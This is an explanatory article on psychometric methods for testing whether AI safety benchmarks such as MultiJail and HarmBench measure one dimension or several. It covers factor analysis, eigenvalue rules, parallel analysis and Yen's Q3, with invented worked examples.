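# Testing whether a safety benchmark measures one dimension or several: exploratory factor analysis, Yen's Q3 and the effect of refusal

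## A safety benchmark as a test, and what it means for it to measure one thing

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts, most of them requests for something harmful, that evaluators give a language model to see how it responds. Its makers usually sort the prompts into categories such as weapons, fraud and self-harm. Leaderboards, though, often report a single number, the share of prompts across all categories that drew a safe response. HELM Safety, a leaderboard from Stanford University, averages scores from five benchmarks to get its headline score.

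One number is a natural summary if every category reflects the same property of a model. If the categories reflect different properties, the number blends them, and two models can get the same number for different reasons. Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests, has methods for telling these cases apart, because the same question arises with a school exam that mixes algebra and geometry. In 2026 several research groups applied these methods to safety benchmarks and reached different conclusions. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, concluded that a benchmark called MultiJail measures mainly one thing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, concluded that HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, does not. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for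 AI Safety*, needed three factors to describe a suite of eight benchmarks.

### The response matrix

All of these studies start from the same kind of table, which Truong and Koyejo's 2026 textbook *AI Measurement Science* calls the response matrix. In the version for safety testing, described in the chapter *Data*, each row is a model, each column is a prompt, and each entry records whether the response was safe (1) or unsafe (0). In testing terms, each prompt is an item and each model is a test-taker.

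One example is MultiJail, which Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built from 315 English prompts in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. They took 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection of attack dialogues published by Anthropic, keeping only the opening sentence of each dialogue. Native speakers then translated the prompts into nine languages, including Chinese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese, for 3,150 prompts in all. Each prompt has one or more tags from a set of 18 harm categories. A prompt tagged for both weapons and violence counts towards both category scores, so the two scores will agree to some extent because they share items.

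Not every prompt is plainly harmful. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rate the English wording of the 315 prompts on a five-point scale, it placed 45 in the two most benign grades.

Zhang and colleagues counted each model configuration as a test-taker. They ran most of their 16 models at four sampling settings, which control how much randomness goes into the choice of words, and got 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 to 5, with 0 for invalid ones. In the matrix, grades of 4 and 5 became 1, grades of 1 to 3 became 0, and invalid answers were treated as missing. Both of the top grades describe refusals, so a 1 is in effect a refusal. Four settings of one model tend to behave alike, so these 61 rows hold less independent evidence than 61 different models would.

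### The latent trait and the 2PL model

The simplest way to score a row is to count its ones. The trouble is that the count depends on which prompts the model happened to face. Item response theory (IRT) is a family of models that separates the two, by predicting each response from a property of the test-taker and some properties of the item. The test-taker's property is the latent trait, written θ: a quantity that nobody observes directly and that the analyst estimates from the whole pattern of responses. The version that most of this work uses, the 2PL model, gives each item two parameters:

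P(safe) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The parameter b is the item's difficulty, the value of θ at which a safe response is as likely as an unsafe one. On a safety benchmark, a difficult item is a prompt that few models respond to safely. The parameter a is the item's discrimination, which sets how steeply the probability of a safe response rises as θ passes b.

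In an invented example, model A has θ = 2 and model B has θ = −2. An easy fraud prompt has b = −1, a hard weapons prompt has b = 1, and both have a = 1. On the fraud prompt, A responds safely with probability σ(3) = 0.95 and B with probability σ(−1) = 0.27. On the weapons prompt, the probabilities are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−3) = 0.05. If the weapons prompt's discrimination, a, is raised to 2, they become σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(−6) = 0.002, so a single response to this prompt distinguishes the two models better.

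Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that estimates of θ stay on a common scale even when different models answer different subsets of the items, whereas raw pass rates do not. The estimates need care, because a safety study may have a few hundred items and fewer than a hundred models, while human exams often have thousands of candidates. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) also warn, in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, that AI benchmark data often departs from the conditions of human testing. To test how stable their estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves, fitted the 2PL to each, and checked whether the 25 most discriminating items in one half were as discriminating in the other. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, those items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination. A prior that pulls extreme estimates towards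 ordinary values raised the figure to 68%.

### One trait and local independence

A benchmark is unidimensional if a single latent trait explains the responses, apart from chance. Local independence makes "apart from chance" exact. It is the condition that, among test-takers with the same θ, responses to different items are unrelated. For two items with responses X₁ and X₂,

P(X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 1 | θ) = P(X₁ = 1 | θ) × P(X₂ = 1 | θ)

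where the bar reads "given". With more items, the right-hand side becomes the product over all of them.

Items can meet the condition and still be correlated across a pool of models with different values of θ, as the invented models show (with a = 1 again). A responds safely to both prompts with probability 0.95 × 0.73, or about 0.70, and B with probability 0.27 × 0.05, or about 0.01. In a pool made up half of models like A and half of models like B, both responses are safe about 35% of the time. The pool's safe rates on the two prompts are 0.61 and 0.39, so if the responses were unrelated across the pool, both would be safe only 0.61 × 0.39, or about 24%, of the time. The excess comes entirely from mixing two values of θ and disappears among models with the same θ.

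The two standard checks for whether a benchmark measures one thing are exploratory factor analysis and Yen's Q3. Exploratory factor analysis finds how many underlying factors are needed to reproduce the correlations across the item pool. Yen's Q3 measures the correlation that remains between two items after accounting for a fitted trait.

*Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010), a study of a physics test, notes that unidimensionality and local independence are equivalent when there is only one trait. However, local independence can fail even without a second trait that runs through a whole category. Two prompts may be near copies of each other, so that a model that fails on one also fails on the other. This could easily happen in MultiJail, where every prompt exists in ten language versions and a model that mishandles a request in one language may well mishandle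 it in several.

### Harder categories and separate traits

Models respond safely to some categories far more often than to others, but this is not evidence that the categories measure different things. Pooled over all the configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested, the safe rate on MultiJail runs from 0.865 for child abuse to 0.978 for attempts to obtain personal information. Differences in b alone could produce such a spread.

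The important comparison is between models within each category. The table below adds a third model, C, with θ = 0, to the invented pair and gives two versions of the weapons category. All the figures are invented probabilities of a safe response.

| Model | Fraud (b = −1) | Weapons, same trait (b = 1) | Weapons, second trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (θ = 2) | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| C (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
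| B (θ = −2) | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Average | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Both versions of the weapons category are harder than fraud by the same amount. In the same-trait version, the models rank in the same order as on fraud, because with a positive a the 2PL curve rises with θ on every item, so a model with more of the trait is more likely to respond safely on all of them. In the second-trait version, B is the worst of the three on fraud and the best on weapons, while A still beats C. A single θ cannot produce both rankings. It could produce an exact reversal, if a were negative on the weapons items. The averages in the bottom row are the same in both versions, so category averages cannot show whether the benchmark measures one trait or two.

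Real response matrices are noisier than this, and with a handful of prompts per category two models can swap places by chance, so a statistical test is needed. Stewart and colleagues argue that when models respond differently to different groups of items, either the items measure different constructs or they measure one construct at different levels of difficulty, and that a benchmark's own category labels are only hypotheses about which it is. An IRT model can help decide because it estimates each item's difficulty and then shows whether any structure is left after accounting for it.

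### Dominant, sufficient, and named "safety"

A statement such as "safety is unidimensional" can mean at least three things, and readers can easily take evidence for one as evidence for the others.

In the weakest sense, a benchmark measures one thing if one dimension is dominant, meaning that it accounts for much more of the correlation among items than any other. Psychometrics has a related formal concept called essential unidimensionality. *Human- vs. AI-generated tests* (2025) explains that this concept focuses on the covariance that remains between pairs of items after accounting for the latent trait. Essential unidimensionality allows a little of this covariance, while strict local independence allows none.

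One dimension is sufficient if only chance variation remains after accounting for it, so that adding a second trait would not improve predictions of responses that were not used to fit the model. A dimension can dominate without being sufficient. In an invented benchmark of 300 prompts, for example, 280 follow one trait closely and 20, all about chemical weapons, depend heavily on another. The main trait would account for most of the correlation in the matrix, and an analyst who checked only for dominance would conclude that the benchmark measures one trait, even though that trait poorly describes the 20 prompts a government might care about most.

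Stewart and colleagues distinguish a construct, the attribute that a test is meant to measure, from a latent dimension, the statistical axis that the analyst estimates from the data. Finding the axis does not identify the construct. In a matrix of harmful prompts, a model that refused every request would have a 1 in every column, and so would a model that recognises harm and refuses only harmful requests, so the matrix could not distinguish them. Researchers have given different names to what such matrices contain. Zhang and colleagues call their θ "safety robustness", Stewart and colleagues looked for "harmful refusal", and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose "refusal strictness" for the factor behind several of their benchmarks. The last name is the most cautious because it does not imply that a model can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

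Computing more statistics from the same table will not show which of these names is right. Truong and Koyejo explain that substantively different structures can imply the same observed responses, so validity has to rest on several kinds of evidence. Their chapter *Conclusion* adds that answering the question also requires domain expertise and theoretical commitments.

### What depends on the answer

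If one trait is sufficient, a model that ranks higher overall should also rank higher in every category, apart from chance differences. If there are several traits, a composite score can still rank models on overall safety, which Stewart and colleagues accept is enough for some purposes, but it cannot show that one model is safer than another on any particular attribute. The composite score also depends on the mix of prompts. In the second-trait version of the invented table, A averages 0.61 and B 0.50 when there are equal numbers of fraud and weapons prompts. If the number of weapons prompts doubles, A falls to 0.50 and B rises to 0.58, although neither model has changed. With one trait, no mix of the two categories could reverse their expected order.

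Whether a benchmark measures one dimension determines whether a single IRT model can cover all its categories. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a factor analysis before any IRT step, and would have treated a multidimensional result as a reason to fit separate models by category. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen items can stand in for several of the individual benchmarks in their suite, cutting the cost by 97–99%. But a short test that draws items from any category works only if all those items measure the same θ. Otherwise, the estimate depends on which items are selected.

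If one trait is sufficient and the item parameters are known, a model's score on one category, such as weapons, is a noisier estimate of the same θ that the whole benchmark estimates. For a model with a true safe rate of 0.9 on independent prompts, the standard error is about 7 percentage points with 20 prompts and under 2 with 315. In this one-trait case, an evaluator would do better to use the total than the weapons score, even when weapons are the only concern. If one trait is not sufficient, the 20 weapons prompts carry information about the model that the total hides, and the evaluator has to accept the noise.

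## How exploratory factor analysis counts dimensions in a table of refusals

Exploratory factor analysis converts the response matrix into a table of correlations, then fits factors to that table. The analyst decides how many factors to keep. Choices at each step can change the number of dimensions found, and some common choices favour finding only one.

### From responses to correlations

The first step is to compute the correlation between every pair of columns. Let pᵢ and pⱼ be the shares of models that responded safely to prompts i and j, and pᵢⱼ the share that responded safely to both. The ordinary Pearson correlation is then

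rᵢⱼ = (pᵢⱼ − pᵢpⱼ) / √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) pⱼ(1 − pⱼ))

The numerator is the excess over chance. For the fraud and weapons prompts in the invented pool of models like A and B, the correlation is about 0.5. A prompt that every model answered safely has no variance, so its correlations are undefined and the analyst has to drop the prompt.

The result is the correlation matrix R, with one row and one column per prompt and 1s on the diagonal. For 300 prompts, it holds 44,850 correlations, one for each pair of prompts.

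### The factor model

Factor analysis tries to reproduce R from a much smaller set of numbers:

R = ΛΦΛᵀ + Ψ

The matrix Λ holds the loadings, which measure how strongly each variable depends on each factor. Φ holds the correlations among the factors. Ψ is diagonal and holds the unique variances, the part of each variable's variance that it shares with no other variable. With a single factor, the equation reduces to rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ for every pair of variables. All the correlations among 300 prompts would then have to follow from just 300 loadings, a condition that real data can easily fail to meet.

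Suppose a benchmark has 18 categories in two blocks of nine, say physical harms and harmful speech. The safe rates of any two categories correlate at 0.7 within a block and at 0.5 between blocks. One factor cannot reproduce these correlations, but two correlated factors reproduce them exactly. Each category loads on its own block's factor at √0.7, or about 0.84, and has a unique variance of 0.3. The factors correlate at 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71, so the correlation between categories in different blocks is 0.84 × 0.71 × 0.84, or 0.5 after rounding.

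The analysis is exploratory because the analyst doesn't specify in advance which category belongs to which block. Many combinations of Λ and Φ therefore reproduce R equally well, and the analyst chooses among them with a rotation, which is designed to produce a simple pattern of loadings. *A Note on Using Eigenvalues in Dimensionality Assessment* (Zopluoglu and Davenport, 2017) points out that uncorrelated factors with mixed loadings can be equivalent to correlated factors with clean ones. Rotation can change the loadings and the correlations between factors, but it doesn't change the number of factors.

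### Eigenvalues, components and factors

Most analysts decide how many factors to keep by looking at the eigenvalues of R. Each eigenvalue is the variance of a weighted sum of the standardised columns, with weights whose squares add up to 1. The first is the largest variance any such sum can have. The second is the largest variance among sums uncorrelated with the first sum, and so on. The eigenvalues add up to the number of columns.

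In the two-block example, the first sum weights all 18 categories equally and has a variance of 1 + 8 × 0.7 + 9 × 0.5 = 11.1. The second gives the two blocks opposite signs and has a variance of 1 + 8 × 0.7 − 9 × 0.5 = 2.1. The other sixteen eigenvalues are 0.3 each.

These numbers come from principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but has a different aim. O'Connor (2026), in *Descriptions of the EFA and BIFACTOR methods*, explains that component analysis compresses the data into fewer summary variables, using all of the variance in the original variables, including error. Principal axis factoring, a common form of factor analysis, is used to find latent causes of the correlations and uses only shared variance. It replaces the 1s on the diagonal of R with estimates of each variable's communality, the share of its variance that the factors explain.

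In the example, every communality is 0.7. Replacing the 1s on the diagonal of the correlation matrix with 0.7 lowers each eigenvalue by 0.3. This leaves 10.8, 1.8 and sixteen zeros, and the two nonzero eigenvalues indicate two factors. Real data never give exact zeros, because the correlations contain sampling error and the communalities are estimates.

Factor analysis and component analysis can lead to contrary conclusions on the same data, as Hattie notes in *Methodology Review* (1985), a survey of indices of unidimensionality. This happened with the suite of eight benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed, where one retention test kept three factors in its factor-analytic version and two in its component version.

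### Prompts or category rates as the columns

The correlations can be computed between single prompts or between whole categories, using each model's safe rate in each category. Human tests usually have far more people than questions, so analyzing single questions is workable. Safety benchmarks have far more prompts than models. The HarmBench matrix of Stewart and colleagues has 398 usable prompts for 81 models, and MultiJail has 315 prompts per language for 61 configurations. A correlation matrix computed from 61 rows can have at most 60 non-zero eigenvalues, however many prompts there are, and chance alone makes some of them large.

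Category rates avoid much of this noise because averaging cancels the chance part of each response. In an invented benchmark with 18 categories of 20 prompts, suppose two prompts correlate at 0.10 if they come from different categories and at 0.12 if they come from the same one. The mean of 20 standardised prompts then has a variance of (1 + 19 × 0.12)/20 = 0.164, and the covariance between two such means is 0.10. Averaging therefore raises the correlation between categories from 0.10 for single prompts to 0.10/0.164, or 0.61, for category means, without any change in the models.

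The share of variance that the first component explains changes just as much, from 10% for prompts to 63% for category means. An analyst who uses that share to judge whether the benchmark is unidimensional would reach opposite conclusions at the two levels. The ratio of the first eigenvalue to the second is 29 at both levels if the correlations are known exactly. With only 61 rows, however, noise would raise the second eigenvalue among the 360 prompts from 1.3 to roughly 10 and reduce the ratio to about 4, while the ratio for category means would typically stay above 10.

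The strong correlation between category means is also weak evidence against separate category traits. If all prompts correlated at 0.10, with no category effect, the means would correlate at 0.69. The category effect lowers this only to 0.61, a difference that a few dozen models could not establish reliably. Unequal category sizes distort the correlations further. A category with five prompts has a noisier refusal rate and would correlate with a 20-prompt category at only 0.45, so it might look distinct just because it is small.

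Zhang and colleagues simulated responses produced by a single trait to show how noise affects the share of variance explained by the first component. That share was 24% with one response per prompt, 73% with ten responses averaged, and more than 85% with thirty. They describe the input to their factor analysis of MultiJail as the binary response matrix, but the correlation matrix they print has 18 categories as its columns.

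Analyses of single questions and of whole fields can also disagree in real data. *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset* (2026) analyses the answers of 29 models to part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions in many fields. The questions clustered by field no more than they would by chance if a single factor explained the answers. But the median correlation between models' accuracies in different fields was 0.43, compared with an average of 0.68 in data simulated from one factor, a gap that would arise by chance in fewer than 1% of cases. The rankings of models therefore varied across fields more than one trait could easily explain.

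### Correlations between zeros and ones

When an analyst works with single prompts, the Pearson correlations between their zeros and ones also depend on the pass rates. Suppose half of the models respond safely to one prompt and 95% to another, and every model that passes the harder prompt also passes the easier one. This is the closest agreement possible with those pass rates, yet the correlation is only 0.23.

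The tetrachoric correlation is meant to remove this dependence. It assumes that each 0 or 1 reflects a continuous, normally distributed tendency to respond safely, and that the response is a 1 when this tendency exceeds the prompt's threshold. It uses the four counts in the two-by-two table of responses to estimate how strongly the two prompts' tendencies correlate. If this assumption holds, a prompt's pass rate affects only its threshold.

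The difference affects how many factors the analysis finds. In an invented example, one trait drives the responses to all the prompts, and the tendencies behind any two prompts correlate at 0.5. Half of the prompts have a pass rate of 50% and the other half have a pass rate of 95%. The Pearson correlations are as follows.

| Pair of prompts (invented) | Tetrachoric | Pearson |
|---|---|---|
| Both at 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 |
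| Both at 95% | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| One at 50%, one at 95% | 0.50 | 0.17 |

In the Pearson column, prompts correlate more with prompts of the same difficulty than with prompts of the other difficulty. A factor analysis of these correlations produces two factors, correlated at about 0.67, even though only one trait exists. Psychometricians call the extra one a difficulty factor. According to Hattie, the psychometrician Roderick McDonald traced such factors to nonlinearity. The probability of a correct response follows a curve, but linear factor analysis fits a straight line, and the misfit at very easy and very hard items looks like another dimension. Wirth and Edwards, in a review of factor analysis for test items, warn that models designed for continuous data do not suit categorical responses.

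Safety data are prone to this error because models refuse most of the prompts in a typical benchmark. If the weapons prompts are harder than the rest, an analyst could mistake a difficulty factor for a weapons factor. An analyst who finds two factors with Pearson correlations should check whether the loadings vary with the pass rates before naming the factors after their content.

Tetrachoric correlations also have weaknesses, which soon appear in small safety studies. With 61 rows and a pass rate of 95%, about three test-takers fail each prompt. If two such prompts were unrelated, the expected number of test-takers failing both would be 0.15, so that cell of the table would usually be empty, which pushes the estimate to −1. Hattie adds that matrices of tetrachoric correlations often have negative eigenvalues, which a true correlation matrix cannot have, and that they can be expected to show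 a single common factor only under certain assumptions of normality. Neither kind of correlation is trustworthy for prompts that nearly every model refuses.

Hardy (2026) argues in *Refactor Analysis* that the choice of correlation is a modelling assumption. A one-factor model can fit the chosen correlations well without describing the responses. Hardy used each one-factor solution to reconstruct the table of zeros and ones, then compared the reconstruction with the original. Across 200 public datasets, the usual measures of fit and unidimensionality agreed closely with one another but were only weakly related to how well the factor recovered the responses, especially responses held out from the fitting.

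### The Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure

Many reports of a factor analysis begin with the Kaiser-Meyer-Olkin measure, or KMO. It compares the ordinary correlations with the partial correlations, where the partial correlation qᵢⱼ is the one that remains between two variables after removing what each shares with all the others:

KMO = Σrᵢⱼ² / (Σrᵢⱼ² + Σqᵢⱼ²), summed over all pairs i ≠ j

The KMO is near 1 when variables share factors with many others, because controlling for those others leaves only small partial correlations qᵢⱼ. It falls when the correlations come from isolated pairs, whose partial correlations stay large. Kaiser labelled values in the 0.90s "marvelous" and values below 0.50 unacceptable.

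The KMO shows whether a factor analysis is worth running, but not how many factors it will find, since several large groups of variables can produce a high KMO as easily as one. The following table compares three invented benchmarks, each with 18 categories.

| Structure (invented) | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | KMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor, all correlations 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | 28 | 0.99 |
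| Two factors correlated at 0.71 | 11.1 | 2.1 | 5.3 | 0.98 |
| Two unrelated factors, 0.7 within blocks | 6.6 | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

The last benchmark measures two unrelated things, yet its KMO still earns the highest label. A fairly high KMO can also occur with many factors in real data. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), a study of how language models answer personality questionnaires, reports a KMO of 0.798 and a test that suggested 19 factors.

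Calculating the partial correlations also requires the inverse of R, which does not exist when the table has more columns than rows. A KMO for 61 test-takers and 315 prompts would therefore need a substitute for the inverse. Using 18 category rates as columns avoids this problem, but the KMO then describes the categories rather than the prompts.

### The scree plot and the eigenvalue ratio

A scree plot shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Real factors should produce a steep drop at the left, followed by a long gentle slope due to noise. The slope resembles scree, the rubble at the foot of a cliff. The analyst keeps the factors before the bend where the drop meets the slope. Raymond Cattell proposed the method in 1966. Its weakness is that analysts can disagree about where the bend is.

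Counting dimensions from eigenvalues leaves room for judgement. *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* used tetrachoric correlations among 2,802 students' answers to 30 physics questions. It described a dominant eigenvalue as one about ten times as large as the others, but accepted unidimensionality as a reasonable assumption even though the first eigenvalue was only about five times as large. The long flat slope of the remaining eigenvalues supports that conclusion.

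The eigenvalue ratio is the first eigenvalue divided by the second, and analysts often take a value above 3 as a sign of one dominant dimension. Zhang and colleagues adopted this threshold for MultiJail and credited it to a textbook by Embretson and Reise. Hattie traces the ratio itself to James Lumsden, who suggested it in 1957 and 1961 without giving reasons and recognised that little was known about how sampling error affects it. In 1980 Hutten described the ratio as widely used, without citing evidence, and took high values to indicate one dimension.

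None of these early proposals justifies a cut-off of 3. Zopluoglu and Davenport note that neither Lumsden nor Frederic Lord, who also recommended the ratio in 1980, gave a criterion for interpreting it. Later papers sometimes cite a source for the cut-off anyway. *Development of the short Creative Expression Interest Scale based on item response theory* attributes the cut-off of 3 to Hattie, whose discussion of the ratio doesn't give one. *Developing a Computerized Adaptive Test to Assess Stress in Chinese College Students* requires a ratio above 4.

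Lord's version also required that the second eigenvalue not be much larger than any of those after it. The two-block benchmark, with a ratio of 5.3, passes the rules of 3 and 4, but it would fail this condition because its second eigenvalue is seven times its third. The ratio measures only how much larger the common part is than the next dimension, and correlated factors have a large common part. With nine categories per block and correlations of 0.7 within blocks, the ratio exceeds 3 whenever the two factors correlate above about 0.52.

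Data with three factors can also look as if they have only one. Zopluoglu and Davenport constructed nine variables that each depended mainly on one of three factors and slightly on the other two, with correlations of only 0.2 among the factors. The first three eigenvalues were 5.45, 0.68 and 0.68, so the first was 8 times the second. When each variable depended on a single factor and the factors were uncorrelated, three factors of the same strength produced three eigenvalues of 1.98 each.

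In the rule's defence, it was meant to detect dominance, and one dimension does dominate the two-block benchmark, where the first component explains 62% of the variance. But that dimension is not sufficient, because the second factor is real.

Slocum-Gori and Zumbo (2010), in *Assessing the Unidimensionality of Psychological Scales*, tested the thresholds of 3 and 4 in a simulation with five-point questionnaire items. They varied the sample size (100 to 800), the skew of the answers and the communality (0.20 or 0.90). Both ratio rules generally did well when communalities were high and badly when they were low. In the hardest condition, with 100 respondents, skewed answers and low communalities, eight of the nine methods they compared did badly even when the data had strictly one factor. Of the simulated conditions, this one is the closest to giving single safety prompts to a few dozen models.

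Every dataset in the simulation counted as unidimensional, in the sense that it had one dominant factor. Its accuracy rates therefore don't show how often a rule reports one dimension when there are two. In some datasets, a second factor accounted for half of the communality of up to six items. The ratio rules were sometimes the most "accurate" methods there because they still reported one dimension. An evaluator worried about a small group of unusual prompts would see the same result as insensitivity to the second factor.

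The ratio is more useful for comparing tests than for passing or failing them. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) applies it, along with the first component's share and a measure of one-factor misfit, to subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The eigenvalues drop more sharply after the first in high school psychology than in abstract algebra. The paper uses such differences as a guide to which subjects need a closer look before fitting a single-trait model.

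### Parallel analysis

An older rule, the default in much statistical software, keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, because 1 is the average. But in a finite sample, even unrelated columns produce some eigenvalues above 1. John Horn's parallel analysis, from 1965, corrects for this. The analyst generates many random datasets with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real one, but no true correlations, and computes their eigenvalues. Horn kept a factor only if its eigenvalue was larger than the average random eigenvalue in the same position. Most analysts now use the 95th percentile instead, because using the average keeps too many factors that arise by chance.

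Parallel analysis works better with more rows. For random data with 61 rows and 18 columns, the second eigenvalue is about 1.9 on average and close to 2.1 at the 95th percentile. The two-block benchmark has a true second eigenvalue of 2.1, but the value in a sample of 61 rows would vary by several tenths, so finding the second factor would depend largely on chance. With 500 rows, random second eigenvalues are around 1.3, and parallel analysis would very likely find the factor.

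Zopluoglu and Davenport measured this loss of power with 15 continuous variables and three factors correlated at 0.7. With 500 rows, parallel analysis found three factors in all 1,000 simulated datasets. With 100 rows, it found three in 22% of them and a single factor in 43%. A large first factor leaves less variance for the later ones, whose eigenvalues must still exceed random eigenvalues computed as if the first factor did not exist. A revised procedure, which builds the factors already found into the random data before testing the next, raised the success rate at 100 rows to 95%. The revised procedure still failed most of the time when each variable depended on several factors. Zopluoglu and Davenport conclude that any method based on eigenvalues gives a lower bound on the number of factors.

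The random data also have to resemble the real data. Stewart and colleagues generated zeros and ones with the same pass rate for each prompt as in HarmBench, which is a better comparison for a table of refusals than normally distributed noise. But these random responses contain no trait, and therefore no difficulty factors. A real trait combined with uneven pass rates could push a second eigenvalue over the threshold even if there is no second trait. To rule this out, an analyst can simulate responses from a fitted one-trait model and check whether the real second eigenvalue is larger than the simulated ones. The study of Humanity's Last Exam compared its statistics with one-factor simulations of this kind.

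Repeated runs of the same model can make the factor count too high, whereas low power makes it too low. The personality study's 375 rows came from 25 models with 15 runs each. The study attributed its count of 19 factors to many weak loadings, but the repetition may have contributed, because parallel analysis compared those rows with 375 independent random ones. If runs of the same model are nearly identical, the data vary by chance about as much as a sample of 25 would, and a threshold set for 375 is far too low. The MultiJail study's 61 configurations would have the same problem. An analyst can keep one row per model, which reduces power, or generate random data in which rows repeat as they do in the real table.

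## How Yen's Q3 is computed and what it detects

Factor analysis uses the correlations in the response matrix to estimate the number of factors, whereas Yen's Q3 starts by assuming that one latent trait is enough. The analyst fits a one-trait IRT model, subtracts its predictions from the responses, and checks whether the residuals still correlate. Wendy Yen proposed the statistic in 1984 as a check on local independence. It gives one value for each pair of prompts, so a benchmark of 315 prompts has 49,455 values.

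### From responses to residuals

Fitting the model gives each prompt its difficulty and discrimination, and each test-taker an estimate of θ. Together they give a predicted probability of a safe response for every cell of the response matrix. The residual is the response minus that prediction:

dₘᵢ = Xₘᵢ − Pᵢ(θₘ)

Here Xₘᵢ is the response, 1 or 0, of test-taker m to prompt i. A positive residual means that the response was safer than the model predicted. Q3 for prompts i and j is the ordinary Pearson correlation between their residuals, taken across test-takers:

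Q3ᵢⱼ = Σ(dₘᵢ − d̄ᵢ)(dₘⱼ − d̄ⱼ) / √(Σ(dₘᵢ − d̄ᵢ)² × Σ(dₘⱼ − d̄ⱼ)²)

The sums run over the test-takers, and d̄ᵢ is the average residual on prompt i. In the following invented example, five models answer two prompts with the same predicted probabilities, which we treat as known.

| Model | Predicted | Item A | Item B | Residual A | Residual B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
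| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The raw correlation between the two items is 0.17. For Q3, both columns of residuals average −0.1. Subtracting that average leaves 0.2, 0.3, −0.6, 0.5 and −0.4 for item A, and 0.2, 0.3, −0.6, −0.5 and 0.6 for item B. The products are 0.04, 0.09, 0.36, −0.25 and −0.24, which add up to zero, so Q3 is 0. The raw correlation is positive because Models 1 and 2 responded safely to both items. But the IRT model gave those responses a high probability, so they contribute little to Q3.

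Suppose item C is a paraphrase of A, with the same five responses and the same predictions. Its residuals are then identical to A's, so the Q3 of A and C is 1.

Five models are far too few for a real analysis. If model 5 had responded unsafely to item B, the Q3 of A and B would have been 0.50 instead of 0.

The residuals also depend on which IRT model the analyst fits. R Documentation's *Estimation of the Q_3 Statistic (Yen, 1984)* uses the Rasch model, in which every item has the same discrimination. R Documentation's *Computing Yen's Q3 statistic for unidimensional Rasch, 1-, 2-, and 3-PL logistic* uses the 2PL by default. If the prompts differ in discrimination, the Rasch curve is too flat for the most discriminating ones. Strong models then do better on those prompts than predicted and weak models do worse, which gives the prompts a positive Q3 with one another even if there is only one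 trait.

A Q3 near zero doesn't prove local independence. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which applies the statistic to university grades, calls it a necessary but not sufficient criterion. Local independence has to hold at every value of θ, but Q3 pools all the models tested. The residuals for two prompts could correlate positively among weak models and negatively among strong ones, and cancel out in the pooled Q3.

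### Two causes of a positive Q3

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, distinguish two ways local independence can fail. The first is response dependence, where the response to one item partly determines the response to another. In their example of a questionnaire about walking, anyone who can walk several miles can also walk one. Asking the same question twice in different words has a similar effect. The second is multidimensionality, where a group of items shares a trait besides the main one.

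*An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017) reports a clear case of response dependence in a physics test. Items 18 and 19 had a Q3 of 0.51 because one built on the other, so knowing the first answer helped with the second. The analysts merged such pairs into single items with several score levels. Item 23 also had high Q3 values with several other items, but the analysts could not explain why.

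Safety benchmarks rarely chain their prompts in this way, since evaluators usually put each prompt to the model in a fresh conversation. Paraphrases and shared templates are more likely to cause correlated residuals. If a benchmark wraps ten requests in the same fictional framing, a model that is vulnerable to the framing may fail all ten. A trait specific to one category of prompts can also correlate the residuals. For example, some models may have had extra training against weapons requests, and they would do better on all the weapons prompts than their θ predicts.

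Q3 is a single correlation, so it can't show whether response dependence or a small extra dimension produced it. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) computed Q3 for several capability benchmarks. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, the average was 0.004, and about 1% of pairs had an adjusted Q3 above 0.2. The paper attributes the high pairs to "shared templates or topical overlap". A shared template is response dependence, whereas topical overlap could be a small dimension. An evaluator could delete or merge copied prompts without losing much, but deleting prompts because they share a trait would remove part of what the benchmark measures.

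Factor analysis doesn't resolve the ambiguity. In *The Effect of Item Response Dependency on Trait or Ability Dimensionality*, Spray and Ackerman (1987) simulated 1,000 people answering 50 questions that all measured one trait, then made some answers copy the previous answer to varying degrees. With no copying, the second eigenvalue was 0.97. When six questions always got the same answer, it rose to 3.56, and those six loaded heavily on the second component. An analyst who saw only the eigenvalues could easily mistake the copying for a second trait. With mild copying, the second eigenvalue stayed near 1.1 or below, so a few loosely related prompts should have little effect on it.

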